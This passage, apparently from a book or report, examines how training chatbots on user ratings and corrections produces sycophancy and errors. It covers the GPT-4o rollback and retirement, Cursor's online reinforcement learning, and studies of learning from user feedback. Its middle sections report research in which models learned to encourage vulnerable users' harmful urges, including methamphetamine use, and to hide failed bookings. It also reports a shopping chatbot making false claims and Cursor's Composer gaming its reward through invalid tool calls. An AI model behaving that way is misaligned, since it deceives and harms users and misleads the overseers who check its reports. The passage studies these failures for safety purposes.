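Outside tests of later models are somewhat reassuring. According to Digital Trends, researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o. The nonprofit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from July 2026, was less likely to reinforce apparent delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. Everyday agreement is harder to judge. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* reported in September 2026 that users were still divided over whether ChatGPT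 had stopped flattering them. In the article's small informal test, ChatGPT partly objected to one opinion about social media and answered "Broadly, yes" to the opposite opinion.

GPT-5 was also more accurate than GPT-4o. On prompts typical of real use, with web search available, the standard GPT-5 model's share of factual claims with an error was 26% lower, and its share of answers with a major error was 44% lower. Another model did most of the checking, and people who rechecked part of its work agreed with it 75% of the time. GPT-5 and GPT-4o differed in far more than sycophancy, so the drop in flattery may have contributed little to the gain in accuracy. But the result shows that a company can reduce flattery without making a model's answers less correct.

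### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying subscribers after users protested, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* pointed out that people without delusions can form powerful bonds with a model, and argued that companies should give users several months' notice before withdrawing one.

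Within four months, OpenAI had heard loud complaints that GPT-4o flattered people too much and that its successor was too cold. These complaints probably came from different people, and a model trained on the average of their ratings might suit neither group. OpenAI had acknowledged in April that no single default personality could suit all 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI was also under commercial pressure to win the second group back. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5 after consulting more than 170 mental health experts, and reported 65% to 80% fewer answers that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. That same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange", according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. An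 OpenAI spokesperson defended the company's attention to return rates by saying that people come back to a product because it is useful. That is often true, but users had also come back more often to HH.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. By then only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day. OpenAI had restored the model only to paying subscribers, so if that figure covers everyone who uses ChatGPT, it understates the model's popularity among subscribers. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were distressed and a few had begun building their own versions. Outside software developers kept access to the model, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

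These protests are good evidence that people's liking for GPT-4o was more than a first impression, but weaker evidence about its quality. OpenAI reported that the users who wanted it back valued its warmth and its help with creative ideas, neither of which is the same as flattery.

### What OpenAI does with user feedback now

OpenAI kept using user signals after April 2025. GPT-5 launched with a *router*, a component that chooses which of several models should answer a message. The company trains it continuously on signals that include when users switch models, which answers they prefer and whether answers are correct. OpenAI doesn't disclose how it weights approval against correctness. Because the router only chooses which model answers, it can't learn to write flattering answers itself, but it could learn to send users to the model that flatters them most.

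In its January announcement, OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users can now choose a friendlier style and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm, so people who want a warm chatbot can have one without making it the default for everyone else. The announcement gives no accuracy figures for these settings, and the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be warmer made more factual errors.

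OpenAI's descriptions of its training data in two 2026 system cards don't explain whether thumbs ratings still contribute to a reward signal, though the company's terms would allow it. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) includes information that users "provide or generate" among the training data, which could mean ratings, conversations or both. The corresponding passage in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) mentions only "diverse datasets".

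For its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026), OpenAI tested the new model on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per answer. As a hypothetical example, ten claims that each have a 5% chance of being wrong give a 40% chance of at least one error, and so do 13 claims with a 3.9% chance each.

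Here the user's complaint only determines which conversations to examine, so a model can't improve its score by pleasing the user. The method misses errors that users didn't notice. It may also make a new model look better than it is, because the test consists of cases that older models got wrong.

OpenAI can also test a new model on real conversations without asking users whether they like it. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it took past conversations from users who allow such use, had the new model rewrite the last answer in each, and used automatic labels to count violations of its content rules. It forecast that unacceptable answers about mental health would fall from about 0.03% to 0.02% of the total, while forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. With a suitable judge, the same procedure could count flattering answers before any user saw them. But it replaces only one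 answer at a time, so it would miss how flattery can build up over a long conversation.

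## Training on simulated users who can be manipulated

The GPT-4o update flattered people so openly that users objected within two days. A model that misled only the few users who rewarded it for doing so would be much harder to notice. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on user ratings can produce such a model. They simulated the users because releasing every new version to real people would have been expensive and, in conversations about drugs or violence, possibly unethical.

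### The training loop

The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters that had already been through safety training. The model talked with users played by another language model, which also rated each answer from 1 to 10 from the user's point of view. The team treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They trained the model on these examples with KTO, a method that learns from examples individually marked good or bad, then used the new version for the next round of conversations. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

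Each round had 160 conversations per environment, of which ten got a thumbs-up and ten a thumbs-down. These labels depend on how the conversations rank against each other, so ten count as good even if all 160 are harmless and their ratings differ by a fraction of a point. Each round therefore moves the model towards whatever pleased users slightly more, and the next round starts from the updated model.

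| Setting | What the user wants | What earns a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft | Encouragement | To encourage the urge |
| Booking help | A flight, hotel, table or ticket | Not hearing about an error | To hide the failed booking |
| Advice on a risky action | An opinion on trying something harmful, such as smoking | Taking the action and enjoying it | To leave out the drawbacks |
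| Political questions | A view on a disputed subject | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model almost always behaved acceptably, except for some of its advice on risky actions and a fairly strong tendency to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour increased sharply within a few rounds in all four settings and became more extreme as training went on. In one set of therapy runs, the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, judged harmful rose to 100% on the most dangerous subjects, among users who rewarded such answers. One trained model told a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days to take a small amount to get through his shifts.

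The team used about 130,000 different opening situations and never showed the model the same one twice, so it had not memorised these answers. They also trained three Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, and all three became harmful too.

### A booking that never happened

The booking setting is the most relevant to accuracy, because whether a booking went through is a matter of fact. For example, a user asks for three theatre tickets, and the model calls a booking tool, which returns an error. The user can't see the call or the error. When the model mentions the problem, the user tends to rate it poorly, so training teaches the model to say it booked the tickets.

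In the earlier arithmetic on wrong answers, a confident mistake scored higher than a correct answer when fewer than one rater in six could check it. Here, no user can check the answer when rating it. They may discover at the theatre that it was false, but by then they have already given it a thumbs-up. Even careful, honest users would give the wrong rating, so removing trolls or gullible people from the data would not help.

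The model also learned subtler ways to avoid admitting the error. Sometimes it acted as if it had not yet tried to book and asked for more details. Other times it suggested that the user might not want to go after all, perhaps because of the weather in New York.

The tool failed every time, which would be unacceptable in a real product. A lower failure rate would give the model fewer chances to learn to lie, but it would not remove the reward for lying when the tool did fail. Lying also spread beyond the setting that rewarded it. A model trained only to give advice on risky actions consistently lied about bookings when the team tested it on them.

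### When only 2% of users reward harm

Every user in the booking setting could plausibly give misleading ratings, since none of them can see the tool. This is much less plausible in therapy talk, where many people would prefer honest advice to encouragement. The team therefore divided the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rated encouragement highly, and others, who rated sound advice highly. The model received notes about each user, which described gameable users as dependent on the chatbot or easily persuaded, and the others as independent.

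When only 2% of users were gameable, the model still learned to encourage their harmful urges while advising the other 98% properly. The gameable users fared about as badly as when they made up a much larger share. In a post summarising the paper under the same title, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the team argues that the number of such conversations matters, not their share. Hillel and colleagues found the same with deliberately planted errors, though in this case no one was attacking the model.

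The way the loop picks its examples may have increased the minority's influence. If the team ranked both groups together, the thumbs-up examples came from the top sixteenth, or 6.25%, of all conversations. Gameable users, at 2% of the total, could then have supplied up to 32% of those examples. A company that trained on a random sample of its ratings would not give them this extra weight.

Average ratings would hide this harm, as they can in an A/B test, and spot checks could easily miss it too. Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's conversations are about personal struggles, and that 2% of those involve a gameable user. If the model gives all of these users harmful advice, it does so in one conversation in 5,000. A reviewer who reads 1,000 random conversations has only an 18% chance of finding at least one.

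### How the model tells users apart

The notes made the task easy, so the team tried other cues. In one run, the only cue was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The model learned to target the users who liked red, and did so faster than when the notes described them as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first.

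In another run, the two groups started with identical messages, so the model could tell them apart only by how they replied. It often confused the two, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others, who would have rated good advice highly.

That run had equal numbers of both groups. The results might be quite different if gameable users were a small minority and no clear cue identified them. Suppose a harmful answer gains a point with a gameable user and loses a point with anyone else. It then gains points on average only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When 2% of users are gameable, the odds against a given user being gameable are 49 to 1, so the model needs a cue more than 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. Notes that describe someone as treating the therapist's words as absolute truth could easily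 meet that standard, but one anxious message probably wouldn't.

Williams and colleagues point out that a memory feature, such as ChatGPT's, could provide the cues a model needs to target individual users. Paid annotators are harder to target this way because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

### Adding safety data

To reduce harmful behaviour, the team mixed two public sets of safety judgements into every round of training. In some runs, these made up as much as 75% of the data. The added data reduced harm slightly in some settings but did little in therapy conversations.

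General safety examples may not conflict with what the model learns from user ratings. An example that discourages insults or help with burglary doesn't show the model how to answer a dependent user who wants permission to gamble. The model learns that from the ratings, which are higher when it encourages the user.

### Filtering out harmful conversations

Williams and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and reject harmful ones before training. To judge harm, they tried a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale. In another version, they used rejected conversations as thumbs-down examples instead of dropping them. Filtering often reduced harm, most noticeably in therapy conversations, but no version eliminated it or was clearly the best.

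In therapy talk and political questions, the filter caught most of the seriously harmful conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the ones that passed. If a mildly encouraging answer gets a better rating than a neutral one, and both pass the filter, the model learns to be more encouraging, even in ways the filter would have rejected. The length example from the over-optimisation experiments works the same way.

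A company could detect this failure by tracking the share of conversations that the filter rejects. For therapy conversations, that share rose during training until it was close to 100%. If only 2% of users were gameable, however, it might rise by just two percentage points. Using the same filter on the finished model's answers would also have blocked most of the harm in these two settings.

Filtering backfired in the booking setting. It stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then relied more on talking people out of booking. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the project, Carroll (2024) describes a user who wanted tickets to an international film festival. The model replied that reading subtitles for several films can be tiring and suggested starting with a shorter one. Carroll compares the problem to whack-a-mole, since the model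 is still rewarded for finding a new tactic after one is removed.

Conditions were favorable for the filter. It had access to the failed tool call, and its instructions stated that the user did not and listed hiding an error as an example of deception. A simple program comparing the model's claims with the booking log would also have caught the false confirmations, but not the remark about subtitles, which may be true. A company that measured only false statements would have concluded that filtering had solved the problem.

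### Standard tests and written reasoning

The team ran the trained models on two sycophancy tests published by Anthropic researchers in 2023 and on a test of toxic language. The therapy-talk and politics models scored slightly worse after training entirely on gameable users. Scores did not change for the booking model or for the therapy model trained with 2% gameable users. Training on risky-action advice reduced measured sycophancy. Adding safety data during therapy training improved the test results considerably but did not remove the harmful behaviour.

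These tests contain quiz questions, poems and arguments to comment on, but nothing in them marks the user as dependent or easily persuaded. In a discussion below the team's post, one of the researchers expected much worse scores if every test question included a description of a gameable user. A company could run such a test cheaply if it knew which descriptions to use, but it might not think to include a trait such as liking red.

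*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studies real participants in the United States, Britain and India who discussed public policy, finance or health with a model. It measures how often the model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and decisions change. This kind of test could still miss manipulation aimed at a minority of users if it reports only the average across participants.

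Reading the model's reasoning was also an unreliable check. When the team asked a therapy model to write down its reasoning before answering a gameable user, the model nearly always described the harmful advice as good for that user. In one deliberately extreme case, according to the notes, thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, yet only one of 20 answers advised against taking it. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so these passages are weak evidence of intent to deceive. But a reviewer looking for openly hostile reasoning would usually have found none.

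### Are the simulated users realistic?

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the feedback is plainly artificial, since people who try something harmful don't reliably enjoy it and then rate the chatbot more generously. They say the experiments are meant to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it would. Given the 2% result, the argument holds even if only a small minority of users reward harmful answers. Those users might do so because they like validation, because the harm comes later, because they can't see what the chatbot did, or because they want to corrupt it.

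There is evidence that such a minority exists. In Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, Sharma, McCain and colleagues found that conversations that risked distorting a user's beliefs or decisions got more thumbs-up than the baseline. They also found signs of severe vulnerability, such as several crises at once, in about one conversation in 300. That is less than 2%, and a vulnerable person won't necessarily reward bad advice. But at that rate, a million conversations would include more than 3,000 with such signs.

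The simulation is less convincing about how strong and consistent the feedback would be. The simulated users rated every answer, but most real users rate almost none, and users who can be manipulated would have to rate answers often enough to influence training. The simulator also applied the same preferences every time, while real people in distress might like an encouraging answer one day and resent it the next.

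Simulated users also talk differently from real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while human users were less sycophantic than the models. The simulated users were sycophantic from the start and became more so as the conversation continued. This casts the most doubt on the booking and risky-action settings, where the simulator wrote replies as well as ratings. The main therapy-talk experiments ended after a single answer, so an escalating conversation can't explain the 2% result.

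Williams and colleagues also cite experiments by Wen and colleagues, in which real people accepted more wrong answers from a model after it had been trained on approval. That result supports the general mechanism, but the models had no information about individual evaluators, so it isn't evidence that a model trained on real ratings would single out particular users.

### Does a larger model do less harm?

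Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated three of the settings, leaving out booking, on 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They made half of the simulated users gameable and measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others, and how this gap varied with model size.

Larger models did much less harm in therapy talk (a correlation of −0.84, where −1 would mean the gap shrank with every step up in size), but more in advice on risky actions (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72). To find out why, the researchers gradually changed the risky-action setting to resemble therapy talk. Telling the models they were therapists was enough to stop the larger ones from doing more harm. But they came close to the therapy-talk pattern only once gameable users no longer wrote in a more approval-seeking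 style than other users. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit reasons for caution, but also to be better at spotting who wants approval.

The training method mattered too. Eshuijs and colleagues used GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt, so it can reinforce a harmful answer only if the model already writes it fairly often. Williams and colleagues selected the extremes from a large pool, which lets a rare harmful answer into the training data. This difference may explain why safety training protected some models in the later study. Two models with about 7 billion parameters and no safety training became roughly as harmful in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models.

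Checking a model early would not have been enough to predict harm. One model with 4 billion parameters showed no increase in harm for the first half of its therapy training, then became worse than the two smaller models in its family. The researchers ran seven standard safety tests before training and considered only one, a sycophancy test, useful. It was a strong predictor only for risky-action advice. Their largest model is small by current standards, and they leave open whether the pattern holds for the most capable models.

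### Rating an answer after its consequences

Many of these problems arise because users rate answers too early, so a company could ask for ratings later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping chatbot that could see the full specifications of three products while the customer could not. They scored usefulness as 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if the product lacked the required feature, and otherwise as the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $1,250 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 would score 0.8.

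When Liang and colleagues trained the chatbot on ratings that simulated customers gave straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily while usefulness fell below zero, meaning that customers would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when none did. The chatbot also did worse than before training on general tests of truthfulness and invented facts. Williams and colleagues saw little change in their test scores, but they tested for sycophancy and toxicity, while the shopping chatbot had learned to make false factual claims.

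In the alternative method, the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before rating the conversation. Satisfaction and usefulness then rose together, and the chatbot told the customer when no product met the requirement. In an online study, real participants who used this chatbot also made better purchases and were more satisfied. As in the other experiments, the training data came from simulated raters.

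Delayed ratings would suit the booking problem, because a traveller without a ticket knows that something went wrong. They would help less with people whose beliefs the chatbot has distorted. Sharma, McCain and colleagues found about 50 cases in which users had come to believe elaborate falsehoods that Claude had endorsed, and many had apparently acted on them by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages. Most still believed the falsehoods afterwards, so a later rating might have been another thumbs-up.

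## Learning from accepted code and from users' corrections

Before asking for a rating, Liang and colleagues had to tell their simulated customers how the purchase had turned out. Programmers often find out for themselves by running the code a model wrote, and then they keep, change or delete it. Users of ordinary chatbots sometimes respond to a poor answer by explaining what was wrong with it. Kept code and written corrections are better evidence than a thumbs-up of whether an answer worked, but programmers also keep faulty code, and users can be mistaken.

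### When a suggestion is worth showing

The code editor Cursor has a feature called Tab that suggests a programmer's next edit. Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, or reject it by carrying on with something else. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains the model on these choices. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and every suggestion that programmers see produces feedback. At Meta AI, by contrast, only about one message in a thousand received a heart.

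In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

A suggestion therefore earns a positive reward on average only if its chance of acceptance is above 25%. At 40% the average reward is 0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15, so the model does better to show nothing. A company that wanted another threshold t could set the reward to 1 − t for an acceptance and −t for a rejection. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on further edits that the model could offer elsewhere in the code.

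Cursor trains Tab with policy gradients, a form of reinforcement learning. The calculation is only valid for suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor has to release each new version to users before it can take the next training step. Releasing a version and collecting the responses takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model showed 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300, the new model would show 790 for the same amount of coding, and programmers would accept 38.4% of them, or 303. On these figures, the main gain was fewer interruptions, because rejected suggestions would fall from 700 to 487 while accepted ones would hardly change.

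### Accepted code can still be wrong

Cursor is reporting on its own product, and Jain does not report testing whether the accepted code was correct. Programmers can judge a suggestion better than most chatbot users can judge an answer, because they usually know what they were about to type. But they press Tab to accept a suggestion before they run the code. Suppose 60% of programmers accept a suggestion that looks right but contains a subtle error, and 20% accept a correct one that uses an unfamiliar function. Under the simplified reward, the faulty suggestion averages 0.35 and the correct one averages -0.05, so training would favour the error.

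Recorded rejections can also be inaccurate. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method, which counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who spends fifteen seconds checking a long suggestion would count as having rejected it.

Cursor gets feedback later for Composer, an agent that makes larger changes to a project in response to written requests. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes turning users' responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. Before each release, Cursor runs the new version on its own coding benchmark and other tests to catch serious regressions. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, edits remained in the project 2.28% more often, users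 sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often, and the delay before responses fell by 10.3%.

The post gives no number of users or margins of error, so these small improvements are hard to assess. Still, an edit that remains in a project is usually stronger evidence of good code than a keypress accepting a suggestion, since the programmer has had a chance to run it. But Composer currently gets its feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, so the feedback can miss faults that appear only with unusual data, which could take months to surface.

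### Two ways for Composer to avoid a penalty

Composer has to make *tool calls*, which are requests to read files or run commands. At first, Cursor discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not receive a negative reward. For example, if a good edit earned 1 point and a bad one lost 1, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success would be worth −0.4 on average, while making an invalid call would be worth 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

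Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor noticed in its monitoring that Composer was editing less, and changed the reward. Meta had faced the opposite problem with its characters, because a reward model trained on thumbs ratings scored clarifying questions too low.

In both of Composer's tricks, doing nothing received a reward of 0, as it does in Tab's simplified reward. That works for Tab, because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing, but it works less well for an agent, because someone who asked for a repair still has a broken program.

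Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is easier to catch with real users than in simulated tasks. A simulation just records a higher score, whereas people trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each hack is in effect a bug report. This argument is convincing for failures that users notice, but less so for hidden security holes or the kind of flattery that test users liked in GPT-4o.

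Besides learning from users, Cursor created tasks for Composer 2.5 by removing a feature from a working program and having the model rebuild it. The program's own tests determined the reward. Cursor saw reward hacking on these tasks too, so training with automatic tests still needs monitoring.

### Finding the complaints in ordinary chats

Most chatbot answers can't be tested by running them, as code can, but users often say when an answer hasn't worked. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, looked for such remarks in a public collection of a million conversations with 25 models. One of the researchers read 300 conversations, of which 223 remained after offensive and non-English ones were removed. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 cases in all. Users repeated or rephrased the request (37 cases), asked for something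 that was missing (24), said that the answer was wrong and what to change (18), or said only that it was wrong (13). Only nine cases were praise.

The team then had an open language model find and classify the feedback. Of the 134 passages it marked, 58 (43%) matched the researcher's, and these made up 58% of the passages the researcher had marked. Many of the model's mistakes were debatable, such as treating a new question as a complaint about the previous answer. Across the whole collection, it found about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with roughly 15 complaints for every expression of praise.

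The first training experiment used about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model learned to imitate them, and GPT-4, acting as the judge, chose its answers over the untrained model's 78% of the time. But a model that had imitated randomly chosen chats won 75% of the time, so most of the gain came from learning to hold a conversation. Training on users' complaints as well, with a method called KTO, brought the win rate to 79%. The benefit from feedback was somewhat larger when two other automatic judges were used. None of these tests measured whether the answers were true.

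### A request the model has not yet received

KTO uses only the fact that a user complained, not the content of the complaint. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, tested whether the content helps. They collected answers that users had complained about and asked GPT-4o-mini to write better ones. In one condition they gave it the original answer and the user's complaint, and in the other only the user's request. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate 20,000 of the new answers.

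The table gives the results for conversations from WildChat, a collection of everyday chats with GPT models. MT-Bench has 80 short two-part questions, while WildBench has longer and more detailed requests from real users. GPT-4 graded the answers to both. WildBench scores can be negative.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
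| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers written without the complaint | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers written with the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the detailed requests, where Vicuna ended below its starting score. KTO mainly helped Mistral, which started with very low scores. This fits the earlier finding that much of the benefit comes from teaching a model to chat.

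Liu and colleagues suggest that the WildBench requests were already clear, and that the training had taught the models to look for unspoken wishes instead of following instructions. This is plausible because, in their training examples, the model sees only the user's first message and learns to write an answer that satisfies the second. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. A model that learns from this exchange in the same way may start giving vegan recipes to people who didn't ask for them. An automatic filter judged that only 47.9% of the complaints in real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

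Liu and colleagues found that requests followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, and that some users praised a model for agreeing to do something harmful. Training on such praise would weaken the model's safeguards.

### How much a correction adds

A thumbs-down shows a company that an answer failed, while a correction can also show what was wrong and how to fix it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured the difference in their 2026 paper. They took answers to difficult questions, mostly on mathematics and programming, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to insert one error into each. For example, it might change an instruction to delete inactive accounts into one to delete all accounts. Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then tried to improve the faulty answers with different amounts of help from a simulated user.

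| What the user said | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The second row is the closest to a thumbs-down. For the smaller model, explaining how to fix the error helped about three times as much as only saying there was one. The stronger model needed less help because it could find most of the errors itself.

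These figures are for a model revising an answer, not for a model after training. The feedback also came from the model that had planted the errors, so the simulated user was never wrong. In real conversations, where the team had no known error to check against, feedback raised the share of complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that earlier studies undervalued corrections because they used AI judges. In the real conversations, they picked out cases where the larger model fixed the problem with the user's help but not without it. The judge saw both revisions and chose the successful one only 34% of the time, often choosing changes of style over the repair. That figure is approximate, because the automatic check of whether a complaint had been resolved agreed only weakly with human annotators on real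 conversations. Misjudged repairs could explain why Liu and colleagues saw little benefit when they compared rewritten answers directly, but they explain less well why training on those answers hurt performance on new, clearly worded requests.

A follow-up message can also show which part of an answer to change. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, calculate this separately for each token of the original answer:

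signal = log P(token, having seen the follow-up) − log P(token, without it)

In their example, a user asks for a yes or no, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only yes or no. With the objection added to the model's input, the extra words become less probable. If the probability of one of them falls from 60% to 20%, the training signal for that word is log(0.2/0.6), or −1.1, and training makes the word less likely. The word "YES" can stay as probable as before or become more so. A thumbs-down would have applied to the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

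### Reasoning improves, knowledge mostly stands still

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned users' complaints into preference pairs for DPO in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, another paper from Meta. They found that about 27% of user messages in WildChat were renewed attempts that contained feedback, while about 1% were praise. Llama 3.1 8B rewrote the answers that had drawn complaints and was then trained to prefer the rewrites to the originals. The model also received a summary of each user's preferences, taken from earlier conversations, so it could link a preference to a particular kind of user instead of applying it to everyone.

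The trained model's win rate on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares answers, rose from 20.9% to 35.2%. Training on answers rewritten without the users' feedback raised it almost as much, to 34.7%. The feedback helped more on held-out conversations from WildChat, where the judge considered what each user had wanted. There the model won 52.0% of comparisons with the original ChatGPT answers, against 46.3% when trained without the feedback. Users' corrections thus seem most useful for requests like those that produced them.

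To test reasoning, the team took 10,000 mathematical solutions that contained mistakes and simulated users who pointed to the faulty step without correcting it. After training, accuracy rose on all four tests. It went from 20.2% to 25.4% and from 14.5% to 18.4% on two sets of mathematics problems, from 26.3% to 33.1% on graduate-level science, and from 44.9% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. These tests have known answers, so the higher scores reflect more correct answers, not just more user approval.

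The test used ideal corrections, though, because human experts had already labelled every step and the simulated users complained only about real mistakes. The paper also doesn't report results for a model trained on the rewritten solutions without the complaints, so it is unclear how much the users' remarks contributed to the gain.

Kleine Buening and colleagues used real users' messages, from 14,000 WildChat conversations. They trained four models with their token-by-token method.

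| Model | AlpacaEval | Hard mathematics and coding prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9% → 46.1% | 9.0% → 7.8% | 58.1% → 58.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3% → 51.9% | 14.0% → 15.5% | 62.5% → 63.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B after imitation training | 34.3% → 35.2% | 2.4% → 2.4% | 23.7% → 24.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B after DPO | 50.4% → 51.8% | 1.7% → 2.0% | 28.4% → 28.7% |

The judge preferred all four models' answers after training, while their MMLU-Pro scores hardly changed, so the training did no broad damage to their knowledge. The model with the largest gain in preference did slightly worse on hard mathematics and coding. Training on real follow-ups evidently did more to match answers to people's preferences than to make them accurate, which is unsurprising because so many of the follow-ups concern length, format or missing detail.

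### When the user is mistaken

Corrections mislead when users reject correct answers. How often this happens depends on how good the model already is. Suppose users object to half of a model's wrong answers and one in 20 of its correct ones.

| Model's accuracy | Justified corrections per 10,000 answers | Mistaken corrections | Share mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,000 | 400 | 29% |
| 95% | 250 | 475 | 66% |
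| 99% | 50 | 495 | 91% |

The rates are invented, and users might object to correct answers less often as they come to trust a model. But if both rates stay fixed, a larger share of corrections will be wrong as the model improves, because it makes fewer mistakes for users to correct. Feedback that helped an early version could therefore make a later one less accurate.

When a user is wrong, a detailed correction can do more harm than a thumbs-down, because it supplies the false answer. If a user insists that the capital of Australia is Sydney, a method that rewrites the answer to satisfy the user may produce "Sydney". The token-by-token method has the same weakness if the model readily backs down. Such a model gives "Canberra" a lower probability after seeing the objection, and training can carry that change over to other people's questions.

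Filtering users' feedback before training helps, but the filter has to catch users' mistakes. Jin and colleagues discarded rewritten answers that a reward model scored below the originals, and removed other low-quality examples. With this filtering, training on the feedback improved results by 23.4 points on the WildChat conversations and 17.7 on standard tests, compared with only 2.5 and 3.3 points without it. A reward model that scores a persuasive falsehood above a correction would still let the user's mistake through, so factual corrections need to be checked against a source or a calculation.

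Users can also give misleading feedback by being polite. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) trained small models every night on the previous day's attempts. A separate model classified each attempt as a success or failure based on the simulated user's reaction. In a customer-service test, the simulated users could see the conversation but not whether the system had carried out their request. The separate model classified their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

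A shopping test in which users knew what they had received shows how quickly such errors can build up. One version of the separate model treated polite remarks from users who had given up as signs of success. Three of the five shopping agents that learned from it collapsed after training on these failures on the first night. Another version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, and for two weeks four of its five agents stayed close to the performance of agents trained on the true outcomes. They then slowly got worse even though their training data contained few failures, apparently because there were too few clear verdicts to learn from.

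## Complaints that a model has got worse since release

Users' ratings have no effect on a chatbot until the company releases a version trained on them, so they can't explain why a chatbot seems to get worse between two releases. Companies also change a model's instructions, its settings and the machines that run it, and any of these changes can make its answers worse.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

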